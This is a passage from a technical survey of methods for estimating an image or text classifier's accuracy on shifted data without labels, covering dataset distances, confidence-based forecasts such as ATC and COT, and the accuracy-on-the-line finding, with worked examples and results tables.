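5. Compute the same statistics for the real unlabelled data, and put them into the regression.

They made 3,000 copies for a classifier of handwritten digits and 1,600 for a classifier of photographs in 12 classes, and kept some of each for validation. These synthetic sets supported the first premise well, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 between Fréchet distance and accuracy for both classifiers. They then tried two regressions on real datasets, a linear one that used only the Fréchet distance and a small neural network that also used the means and a compressed version of the covariances.

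| Real test set | True accuracy (%) | Straight line (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits from mail) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Deng and Zheng summarised the errors by root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight than MAE does. The straight line had an RMSE of 9.87 points on digits and 8.62 on photographs, while the neural network had 1.46 and 3.04. These were good results in 2020, but they rest on five real datasets. A cruder method, which counted an answer as right whenever the model's confidence was above 0.7, did better than the neural network on the three sets of photographs, with an RMSE of 1.49. But the same rule missed by 18 points on the digits, and nobody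 could have known which threshold to choose without labels.

Among the photographic test sets, the linear fit made its largest error on Caltech, where it predicted 79.8% accuracy and the classifier got 93.4%. Most Caltech images show one prominent object on a plain background, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered training photographs, so the Fréchet distance is large. Deng and Zheng think the neural network avoided most of this error because it used more information than the distance, and because some synthetic sets probably also combined plain backgrounds with high accuracy. If so, the network did better because its inputs included information about the direction of the shift as well as its size.

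AutoEval assumes that the synthetic changes resemble the real ones. When Deng and Zheng edited the three photograph sets in ways that were absent from the neural network's training, such as cutting out patches or shearing the image, its accuracy predictions remained reasonable on all nine edited versions. But the network predicts an accuracy for any test set, and Deng and Zheng point out that the prediction would be clearly wrong for one with entirely different classes.

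### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

In 2021, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested the third premise more broadly in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They compared several distances on a dozen networks trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. For each distance, they fitted a linear regression on synthetic corruptions, such as added noise or blur, and used it to predict accuracy on other synthetic corruptions and on natural shifts, which come from how people collected the images: newly gathered photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

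Distances predicted accuracy well on unseen synthetic corruptions. A forecast of no change in accuracy was off by 33 points on average, while the regression on the Fréchet distance was off by only 3.9. This was as good as the paper's own method, difference of confidences, which uses the fall in the model's average confidence. Regression on distances was much less accurate on natural shifts. A forecast of no change was off by 23 points there, and PAD brought no significant improvement. MMD was the best of the distances, with an error of about 10 points. Using the model's average confidence as the forecast, without regression, gave an error of 9.2 points, and difference of confidences gave 5.0.

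So the relation between distance and accuracy held within a family of shifts but changed from one family to another. On real data, AutoEval's straight line, also fitted on synthetic sets, had errors similar to MMD's. Guillory and colleagues suggest that the distances may mainly capture what matters in synthetic corruption, or that synthetic corruption may be the wrong data for learning the relation. They have some evidence on the second explanation. When they fitted the regressions on natural shifts and predicted accuracy on the deliberately hard ImageNet-A, every method improved, but the distances still did clearly worse than average confidence. ImageNet-A is an extreme case, with an average drop of 87 points, so this result doesn't show how well distances fitted on some natural shifts would predict accuracy on more ordinary ones.

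### Words, grammar and meaning

A single distance for text combines changes that may affect a model very differently. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder et al., 2023) splits the distance into three measures, each comparing one text with the whole training set.

Vocabulary drift is high if x has many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that are rare in the training data. For the n such words w in x, it is

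−(1/n) Σ log P_train(w)

"The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are far apart on this measure, although they mean nearly the same.

Structural drift replaces each word with its part of speech and measures how surprising the sequence is, given the sequences in the training data:

−(1/|x|) Σ log P_train(tagᵢ | the four tags before it)

Two sentences with the same grammar and no words in common score as close.

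Semantic drift is a change in a word's meaning but not its spelling, as when "sick" means "very cool" instead of "ill". A language model represents each occurrence of a word by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the context. To measure semantic drift in x, Chang and colleagues take the average cosine distance between each content word's embedding in x and its embeddings in the training data, then average over the content words.

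Unlike the earlier methods, theirs also needs labelled data from only one domain for fitting. They fitted a logistic regression on the benchmark to predict from the three measures whether the model will classify each text correctly. To forecast accuracy on a new dataset, they averaged the predicted probabilities across its texts. They tested this on sentiment in Amazon reviews, where the new data came from a different product category or year, and on natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), where it came from a different type of source. The table gives each method's RMSE as a percentage of the error from predicting no change in accuracy, so a method that scores above 100% is less accurate than predicting no change.

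| Distance from the training data | Product category | Year | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 98% | 106% | 119% |
| Embedding distance, before training on the task | 94% | 92% | 108% |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 52% | 85% | 81% |
| Embedding distance, after training on the task | 82% | 237% | 142% |

The three-part measure is the only one that clearly beats the baseline in every column. However, the changes in accuracy were small. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 points across product categories, 0.2 across years and 1.8 across sources, and in many cases it rose. Halving the error on product categories therefore meant reducing it from roughly 1.5 points to 0.8. These experiments can't show how well the measures would work on a shift that lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points.

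Embedding distances from the trained model (last row of the table) gave by far the worst forecasts of accuracy on two of the three shifts, but by far the best ranking of individual texts. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on new data was 0.82, 0.83 and 0.68, compared with 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53 for the three-part measure. When a model trained on telephone conversations was tested on fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The embedding distance forecast missed the new figure by 7.2 points, while the three-part measure missed it by only 0.9, even though it could barely rank the texts. Chang and colleagues conclude that training on the task preserves the order of the distances but distorts their scale. The trained model's embeddings are therefore useful for choosing the riskiest texts to send to a human reader, but not for forecasting an accuracy percentage.

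### Large shifts that do no harm

Accuracy on Caltech was high despite its large distance. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is common. The paper studies models that read a labelled table, such as patient or customer records, and predict the labels of further rows without retraining. Seven of its 14 shifts were harmful, which it defines as an accuracy drop of more than 4.8 points.

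They looked closely at four of the seven harmless ones. Here AUROC is the chance that a batch of new data gets a higher shift score than a batch of benchmark data. MMD scored 1.00 on all four. Two other distances, one to the nearest training points and one to the training mean, scored at least 0.92. Yet accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a bank marketing dataset, 3.1 on census records and 2.8 on credit defaults, and it rose by 2.3 on hospital readmissions. (Two scores based on the model's outputs were less consistent and went as low as 0.72.)

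"Harmless" here means that accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points, which a statistical formula gives as the smallest drop that samples of 1,280 rows can reliably distinguish from noise. This threshold does not measure how much loss a user can tolerate, and a bank might well mind losing 4.4 points. The cases where accuracy rose are more convincing. On another census dataset, a model that predicts who has a high income was tested on new data about women, and its accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Fewer of the women had high incomes, so "low income" was the right answer more often. Twelve of the 15 existing detectors in the study raised the alarm on practically every batch.

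In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch in radar images of vehicles. They trained 50 copies of a network, differing only in their random starting weights, on simulated images with heavy noise added. They counted an image as familiar if its features were about as close to those of some training image as training-type images usually are. For the four copies they studied in detail, 48 to 92% of the simulated images without the noise counted as unfamiliar, but the networks got 91 to 99% of them right. Only 16 to 32% of real radar images counted as unfamiliar, but accuracy on them was lower, at 69 to 87%.

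Across all 50 copies, the share of familiar images correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of four datasets, the real radar images, and that correlation was weak (r between 0.30 and 0.36). This test requires choosing between near-identical models, which is harder than telling an easy dataset from a difficult one. Familiarity was somewhat informative about single images, since all four copies were 10 to 24 points more accurate on familiar real radar images than on unfamiliar ones.

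Nguyen and colleagues explain the mismatch with a formula. Let r(x, y) be the probability of an input-label pair in the new data divided by its probability in the benchmark. If every pair that occurs in the new data can also occur in the benchmark, then

degradation = E_bench[(r(x, y) − 1) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]]

The last factor is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the degradation depends only on how the frequency of the inputs it gets wrong changes. For example, a model gets 4 sharp photographs and 6 blurred ones wrong in a benchmark of 100. If sharp photographs become half as common and blurred ones three times as common, the degradation is 4 × (0.5 − 1) + 6 × (3 − 1) = 10 points.

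Suppose instead that half of the sharp benchmark photographs were taken indoors and half outdoors, and the model gets 95% of each right. In the new data, 80% of the images are sharp outdoor photographs and 20% are blurred. PAD is 0.4, as before, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.25, twice as large as before. Accuracy is still 90%, because the model is just as accurate on the sharp outdoor photographs as on the indoor ones they replaced.

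The radar results fit this account, since removing the noise moves images away from the training data and also makes them easier. The formula is importance weighting applied only to the mistakes. A distance loses information that the formula uses, because it reduces r to a single number without accounting for where the mistakes are.

Computing distances in the model's own feature space doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector meant to detect harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to disagree with its original predictions on the new data while still classifying labelled benchmark examples correctly, which is easier if the new data are unfamiliar. The better of its two versions detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets, and raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches on four of the seven harmless ones. But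 on the bank marketing data, it raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time. They attribute this to the same cause, that the detector's score depends on the whole input space while degradation depends only on the part where the model errs. They propose raising the alarm only if the model's average confidence also falls.

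## Confidence and the shape of a model's predictions

A distance between datasets takes no account of where a model makes its mistakes. The model's own outputs may help with that. For each input, a neural network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ)

The model answers with the most probable class, and the probability of that class is its confidence.

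Models tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong. If the relation between confidence and accuracy on the benchmark also holds on the new data, we can estimate the model's accuracy from its outputs on the new inputs, without labeling them.

Good evidence links low confidence to error. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, explain the link geometrically. A network's last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries, and the size of a logit is proportional to the input's distance from one of them. Misclassified inputs tend to lie much closer to the boundaries than correctly classified ones. Distance is a useful predictor of error only if the boundaries run through regions with few inputs, rather than through dense clusters.

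A model's average confidence may not match its accuracy on new data, even if it does on the benchmark. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7, and likewise at every other level, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Modern networks are usually overconfident. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled benchmark data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that this kind of calibration frequently fails under covariate shift, even though the correct labels stay the same. In the running example, the model's confidence is 0.90 for every photograph, which matches its accuracy on the benchmark but is 10 points too high on the new images.

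Recalibrating the model for out-of-distribution data would require knowing its accuracy on that data, which is what we are trying to predict. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows that existing recalibration methods, all based on benchmark data, rely on an overestimate of that accuracy.

### Three forecasts

Average confidence (AC) takes the model's confidence at face value:

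AC = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ)

The photograph classifier has a mean confidence of 0.96 on sharp images and 0.80 on blurred ones. For a test set with 40% sharp and 60% blurred images, AC predicts an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.864, or 86.4%.

Guillory and colleagues proposed difference of confidences (DoC) to correct for the overconfidence that is already visible on the benchmark. It subtracts the fall in average confidence from benchmark accuracy:

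DoC = accuracy_bench − (AC_bench − AC_new)

Average confidence on the benchmark photographs is 92.8%, so it falls by 6.4 points, and DoC forecasts 90 − 6.4 = 83.6%.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) counts inputs instead of averaging over them. Where Deng and Zheng had to guess a confidence threshold, Garg and colleagues take it from the benchmark:

1. Give each prediction a score s(x), such as its confidence.
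2. Choose t so that the share of benchmark inputs with s(x) < t equals the model's error rate on the benchmark.
3. Forecast the error rate on the new data as the share of new inputs with s(x) < t.

The score can also be negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability. Two predictions may both have a confidence of 0.6, but the one that puts the other 0.4 on a single class has a higher negative entropy than the one that spreads it over four.

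In the running example, 2.5% of sharp images and 40% of blurred ones fall below the threshold. The total share below the threshold is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 10% on the benchmark, which matches the error rate, and 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 40 = 25% on the new images. ATC therefore predicts 75% accuracy on the new images.

| Method | Forecast | If true accuracy is 80% | If true accuracy is 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
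| AC | 86.4% | 6.4 points too high | 18.4 points too high |
| DoC | 83.6% | 3.6 points too high | 15.6 points too high |
| ATC | 75% | 5 points too low | 7 points too high |

AC and DoC overestimate accuracy because the model is more overconfident on blurred images (by 10 points) than on sharp ones (by 1 point). DoC subtracts the benchmark's average overconfidence of 2.8 points, but the average on the new images is 6.4 points if the labelling rule is unchanged. ATC's threshold matches the total number of errors on the benchmark, but not the number in each group. It counts 40% of blurred images as errors when the model gets only 30% of them wrong, and this excess affects its estimate more when most images are blurred.

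The 68% figure comes from the case with the new labelling rule, which changes neither the model's outputs nor the three forecasts. ATC comes closest to 68% only because its forecast is the lowest.

Real shifts can also have several causes at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most research on estimating accuracy without labels makes strong assumptions about the cause of the shift, and it considers the case where a new population and faulty data occur together. A broken camera may change a model's confidence in ways that no population change would.

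### When a threshold works

ATC was a large improvement when it appeared in 2022. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text classifiers after temperature scaling. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy had a mean absolute error of 0.80 points, compared with 5.76 for DoC and 6.02 for AC.

ATC did much worse on BREEDS, a group of four datasets that regroup ImageNet's categories into broader classes. A model might learn the class "dog" from golden retrievers and then have to recognise huskies. On these new subpopulations, ATC's error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. It was still more accurate than DoC, whose error was 21 to 29 points on the same shifts, but an 18-point error makes a forecast of little use to a clinic with a minimum standard for accuracy.

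Garg and colleagues also tested whether labelled shifts of another kind would improve DoC's estimates. On Living-17, the BREEDS dataset of animals, they fitted a regression to shifts within the familiar subpopulations and applied it to the new subpopulations. DoC's error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without a regression.

To understand why ATC works, Garg and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which each input has two features. The reliable feature is uniformly distributed between γ and c in class 1, and between −c and −γ in class 0. The spurious feature is either 1 or −1, and agrees with the label in most benchmark examples but may agree more or less often in the new data. They proved that if a linear classifier using both features gives the reliable one a positive weight, the ATC forecast converges to the true accuracy, however often the spurious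 feature agrees with the label in the new data.

For example, suppose the reliable feature ranges from 1 to 9 in class 1. The classifier adds 3 times the spurious feature to it and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive, with more confidence the further the sum is from zero. When the spurious feature agrees with the label, the sum is at least 4, so the prediction is always right. When it disagrees, the sum is the reliable feature minus 3, so the prediction is wrong when the reliable feature is between 1 and 3, a quarter of its range. The same holds for class 0 with the signs reversed.

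If the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 20% of the benchmark, the error rate is 5%. To leave 5% of inputs below the threshold, ATC has to set the threshold at a sum of 1 in either direction. The inputs below it then have reliable values from 2 to 4, which is also a quarter of the range. ATC wrongly counts the values from 3 to 4 as errors and misses the confident errors from 1 to 2, but the two mistakes cancel. They still cancel if the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 60% of the new data, where the error rate and ATC's forecast are both 15%.

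The cancellation can fail if the support (the range of values that occur) changes. Suppose the reliable feature in the new data runs only from 1 to 3.5. Among inputs with a misleading spurious feature, the classifier gets 80% wrong, but only 60% fall below the threshold. If such inputs make up 60% of the data, the true error rate is 48%, but ATC predicts 36%. A milder change, to a range of 1 to 5, would preserve the cancellation because all values from 2 to 4 would still occur. Garg and colleagues identify shrinking support as a case in which ATC overestimates accuracy. New subpopulations may make ATC inaccurate for a similar reason, since a husky can have combinations of features that no golden retriever has.

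### Confident predictions in too few classes

AC, DoC and ATC are computed from the confidence of individual predictions and don't account for how the predictions divide among the classes. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. On 100 new photographs it answers "dog" 90 times and "cat" 10 times, always with a confidence of 0.95. AC forecasts 95% accuracy. But if half of the new photographs show cats, at least 40 of the "dog" answers are wrong, and accuracy can't exceed 60%.

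Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call the gap between the predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift. On corrupted versions of two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AC's error grew with this gap. Their remedy, confidence optimal transport (COT), pairs the model's predictions with a set of labels that has the benchmark's class frequencies. Pairing a prediction p with a label y costs

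‖p − y‖∞ = maxⱼ |pⱼ − yⱼ|

where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Among all possible pairings, COT takes the one with the lowest total cost, and its forecast of the error rate is the average cost per prediction.

In the cats and dogs example, COT must use 50 labels of each kind. It pairs 50 "dog" predictions with dog labels and 10 "cat" predictions with cat labels, each at a distance of 0.05. The other 40 "dog" predictions must be paired with cat labels, each at a distance of 0.95. The average distance is (60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.41, so COT forecasts an accuracy of 59%.

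AC is the case where every prediction takes the model's own answer as its label. The distance between prediction and label is then 1 minus the confidence, and the average distance is AC's forecast of the error rate. No other set of labels gives a smaller average, so COT never forecasts a lower error rate than AC. Lu and colleagues also proved that if the class frequencies are unchanged, COT's forecast is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the model is.

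A few very high transport costs can distort an average, so the thresholded version, COTT, uses a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of benchmark predictions with costs at or above it equals the benchmark error rate, then counts the new predictions with costs at or above it. The table gives mean absolute errors in points from the tests by Lu and colleagues, with negative entropy as the score for ATC.

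| Shift | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Entity-30 (BREEDS), new subpopulations | 27.6 | 26.8 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS), new subpopulations | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

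COTT improves on ATC most on the shifts where ATC did worst. On some versions of Nonliving-26, ATC forecast an error rate of about 10% for a model that got almost everything wrong. But COTT's forecasting error of 10.5 points is still large, and ATC does better than COTT on CivilComments. Class frequencies there differ between the benchmark and the new data, so COTT pairs predictions with the wrong mix of labels and forecasts too many errors. If 90 of the 100 animals in the example were dogs, COT would still forecast 59% accuracy for a model that might be right 95% of the time.

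### Measuring the spread of the answers

Other methods turn the spread of the answers into a score. Let P be the prediction matrix, with one row of class probabilities for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, use its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, divided by the largest value it can take:

‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, k) · n)

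Singular values measure how much a matrix varies along independent directions. If all rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 when the model is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally often. It is 0.32 when the model is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.1 when every class always gets the same probability. AC would be 1, 1 and 0.1 in these three cases, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is certain and uses all classes from one that is certain and always gives the same answer.

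Deng and colleagues tested how closely three scores tracked the accuracy of a network that identifies 200 species of birds, using many corrupted versions of the test photographs. R² was 0.30 for AC, 0.35 for ATC and 0.99 for the nuclear norm. They explain that under shift, the features of many inputs collapse into a few clusters, so the model assigns most inputs to a few classes.

*MANO* concentrates on confidence instead. Its score, MaNo, first converts the logits into positive numbers q that add up to 1 for each input, then computes

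MaNo = ( (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ⁴ )^¼

Xie and colleagues proved that MaNo is a function of the average entropy per input (a variant called Tsallis entropy), so it does not depend on which classes the model predicts. In the ten-class example, MaNo is 0.56 when the model is fully certain of every answer, whether the answers cover all ten classes or only one.

The exponential in softmax magnifies errors in large logits. MaNo's contribution is to replace exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2 when the predictions on a dataset are, on average, close enough to uniform by a fixed criterion. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.98, while the replacement gives it 0.81. Xie and colleagues found that the replacement helped on PACS, where their network was badly calibrated, and hurt on OfficeHome, where it was well calibrated.

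Energy keeps information that softmax discards. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a positive constant. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. In their tests, average energy rose as fog in the images became heavier and accuracy fell. Their main score, meta-distribution energy, normalises the energies across the dataset:

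MDE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log( exp(E(xᵢ)) / Σₘ exp(E(xₘ)) )

Shifting all energies by the same amount doesn't change MDE, so it reflects how energies vary within the dataset rather than their overall level. Its rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.98 for images and above 0.84 for text, but these figures come from synthetic shifts. To estimate accuracy as a percentage, Peng and colleagues fit a line to labelled synthetic datasets. This assumes, as AutoEval does, that the synthetic changes resemble the real ones. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) proposes training one evaluator on many models so that it can predict the accuracy of a model that wasn't among them.

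The dispersion score in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) groups the new inputs by the model's predicted class and measures how far apart the groups lie in the network's feature space, using squared Euclidean distance. If the model assigns nearly all inputs to one class, there is little separation to measure. The score needs no training data, and the paper reports that it works well with small samples and unequal class sizes.

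Deng and colleagues (2025) compared most of these scores on two tasks. The first column of the table gives the average R² for a single model across many datasets. The second gives the rank correlation across many models on the same dataset, averaged over six ImageNet shifts.

| Score | One model, many datasets (R²) | Many models, one dataset (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.935 |
| COT | 0.971 | 0.879 |
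| ATC | 0.891 | 0.942 |
| MaNo | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| DoC | 0.865 | 0.935 |
| AC | 0.863 | 0.809 |
| Average energy | 0.795 | 0.290 |

The nuclear norm is clearly the best for predicting how one model's accuracy varies across datasets, but it has no advantage over ATC or DoC for choosing between models. ATC and DoC use each model's benchmark accuracy, which differs between models but stays the same when one model is tested on different datasets. Average energy is a poor way to choose the best model, probably because the typical size of the logits differs between architectures for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

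Scores that reward predictions spread evenly across classes also depend on the true class frequencies. Deng and colleagues made versions of corrupted ImageNet in which some classes were rarer than others. The nuclear norm and COT remained useful as long as the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, and became less reliable below that. AC and DoC tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance.

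When classes are unequal in size, a model can also be overconfident to a different degree in each class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as the F1 score, which is more informative when one class is rare.

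### Knowledge from outside the model

COT's assumption of fixed class frequencies can be very useful where it holds. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same calculations as COT and COTT, under the names POT and TPOT, to a radar used to detect ships and buoys among reflections from waves, in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording of about a minute, and forecast the error rate of each on 70 other recordings from the same three days, in calmer and rougher seas.

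Zang and colleagues averaged the forecasting errors within bands of true error rate and then across the bands, so that many easy recordings would not outweigh the hard ones. When the detectors only had to tell targets from waves, AC's forecasts were off by an average of 32.2 points, ATC's by 27.1, POT's by 3.8 and TPOT's by 2.2. With five classes, AC's were off by 38.3 points and TPOT's by 6.2. AC and ATC were least accurate on the recordings where the detectors made the most errors, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about. Zang and colleagues also assume that the class proportions stay the same as in training. This assumption is plausible for a radar watching the same two buoys for three days, but less so for one beside a busy shipping lane.

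A second model can supply class frequencies when the benchmark's are out of date. SoftmaxCorr, one of the scores compared by Deng and colleagues, uses the matrix PᵀP/n, whose off-diagonal entries grow when the model divides its probability between classes. The score is the similarity between this matrix and a diagonal matrix of class frequencies. A large vision-language model, a network trained on images with captions, estimates those frequencies from the new images. On ImageNet-A, the deliberately hard set of photographs, SoftmaxCorr ranked models with a ρ of 0.964, compared with 0.839 for the nuclear norm and 0.828 for ATC.

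*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses the second model's answers as well. Its method, FRAP, works with CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes:

1. Rescale CLIP's scores so that its probabilities on the new images are as close as possible, overall, to those of the model under test. Without this step, CLIP's probabilities are nearly uniform.
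2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products. The sum is high when the tested model agrees with the average and both are certain.
4. Choose a threshold for this sum on the benchmark, as in ATC, and count the new images below it as errors.

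Over 18 shifts, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, 8.48 for ATC with negative entropy and 12.30 for AC. It was the best method on six of the shifts, including all four of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the natural shift of CIFAR-10, its error was 2.1 points and COTT's was 12.0. On corrupted ImageNet, it was less accurate than either COTT or ATC.

The paper tests how much of this comes from CLIP. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.32 points, so CLIP is not accurate enough to replace human labellers. Replacing CLIP's probabilities with random ones in the full procedure gave an error of 8.10 points, close to ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only about 1.5 points of improvement. The choice of scaling made a slightly larger difference with SigLIP, another vision-language model. Its average error was 7.32 points with the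 learned scaling and 5.65 with a fixed one, and a forecaster without labels would not know which to choose.

An outside model helps when it makes different mistakes from the model under test. For example, it may recognise huskies even if the tested model's training data contained none. But it has no extra information about a new labelling rule, so the forecast for the relabelled photographs could be as wrong as before.

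The same experiments also show how much a method's error depends on the models tested. In the 2022 study by Garg and colleagues, ATC was off by 3.5 points on shifted sets of handwritten digits and AC by 14.8. The FRAP tests used a different small network and included versions saved at several stages of training. In those tests, ATC was off by 13.8 points on digits and AC by 2.0.

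## The benchmark score itself as a predictor

DoC and ATC rank models well partly because both use each model's benchmark accuracy. That score may be a useful predictor by itself. It is available before any new data arrive, and developers already rely on it when they pick the model with the highest score and expect it to be the best on other data.

### Re-made test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this expectation under the mildest shift they could arrange. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps used to create the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same source, the Tiny Images collection, and two of the researchers labelled them by the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and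 paid crowd workers to check them. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the original and new test sets.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than sampling noise could explain. But the order of the models hardly changed, and new accuracy was close to a linear function of the original accuracy (both in per cent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

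ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. If the drop had instead come from researchers inflating the scores by tuning their models on the same test images for years, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. But both slopes are above 1, so the better and mostly later models lost less.

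### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on benchmark data and on new data. They then plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis. The points often lie close to a straight line once both axes are rescaled, a finding called accuracy on the line.

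The rescaling is the probit transform, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale must eventually fail. The probit scale avoids this by stretching both ends. Four of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested show the effect.

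| Model | Original (%) | New (%) | Drop (points) | Original (probit) | New (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| CudaConvNet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.14 | 1.70 |

The drops in accuracy range from 2.9 to 12.5 points, but every model falls by about 0.45 on the probit scale. The best model's small drop therefore doesn't show that it is unusually robust, because the same probit drop amounts to fewer points when accuracy is close to 100%.

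The fit was very close on many of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark data | New data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-made test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The re-made ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 |
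| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size or settings, stopping its training early, or giving it as little as 1% of the training data only moved it along the line relating benchmark accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. Even logistic regression fell on the same line as the deep networks.

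The clearest exception was Camelyon17, in which models look for breast cancer in tissue images and the new data come from a hospital not included in training. Among models with 95% accuracy on the benchmark, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

### How a line can arise

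The distance bounds do not explain the linear trend between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new data. They limit only how far apart the two can be, so they make new accuracy predictable only where it is nearly equal to benchmark accuracy. Under the linear trend, new accuracy is predictable even though it is much lower than benchmark accuracy.

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that produces such a line. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy satisfies

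Φ⁻¹(acc_bench) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies the standard deviation by γ and changes the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_bench) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

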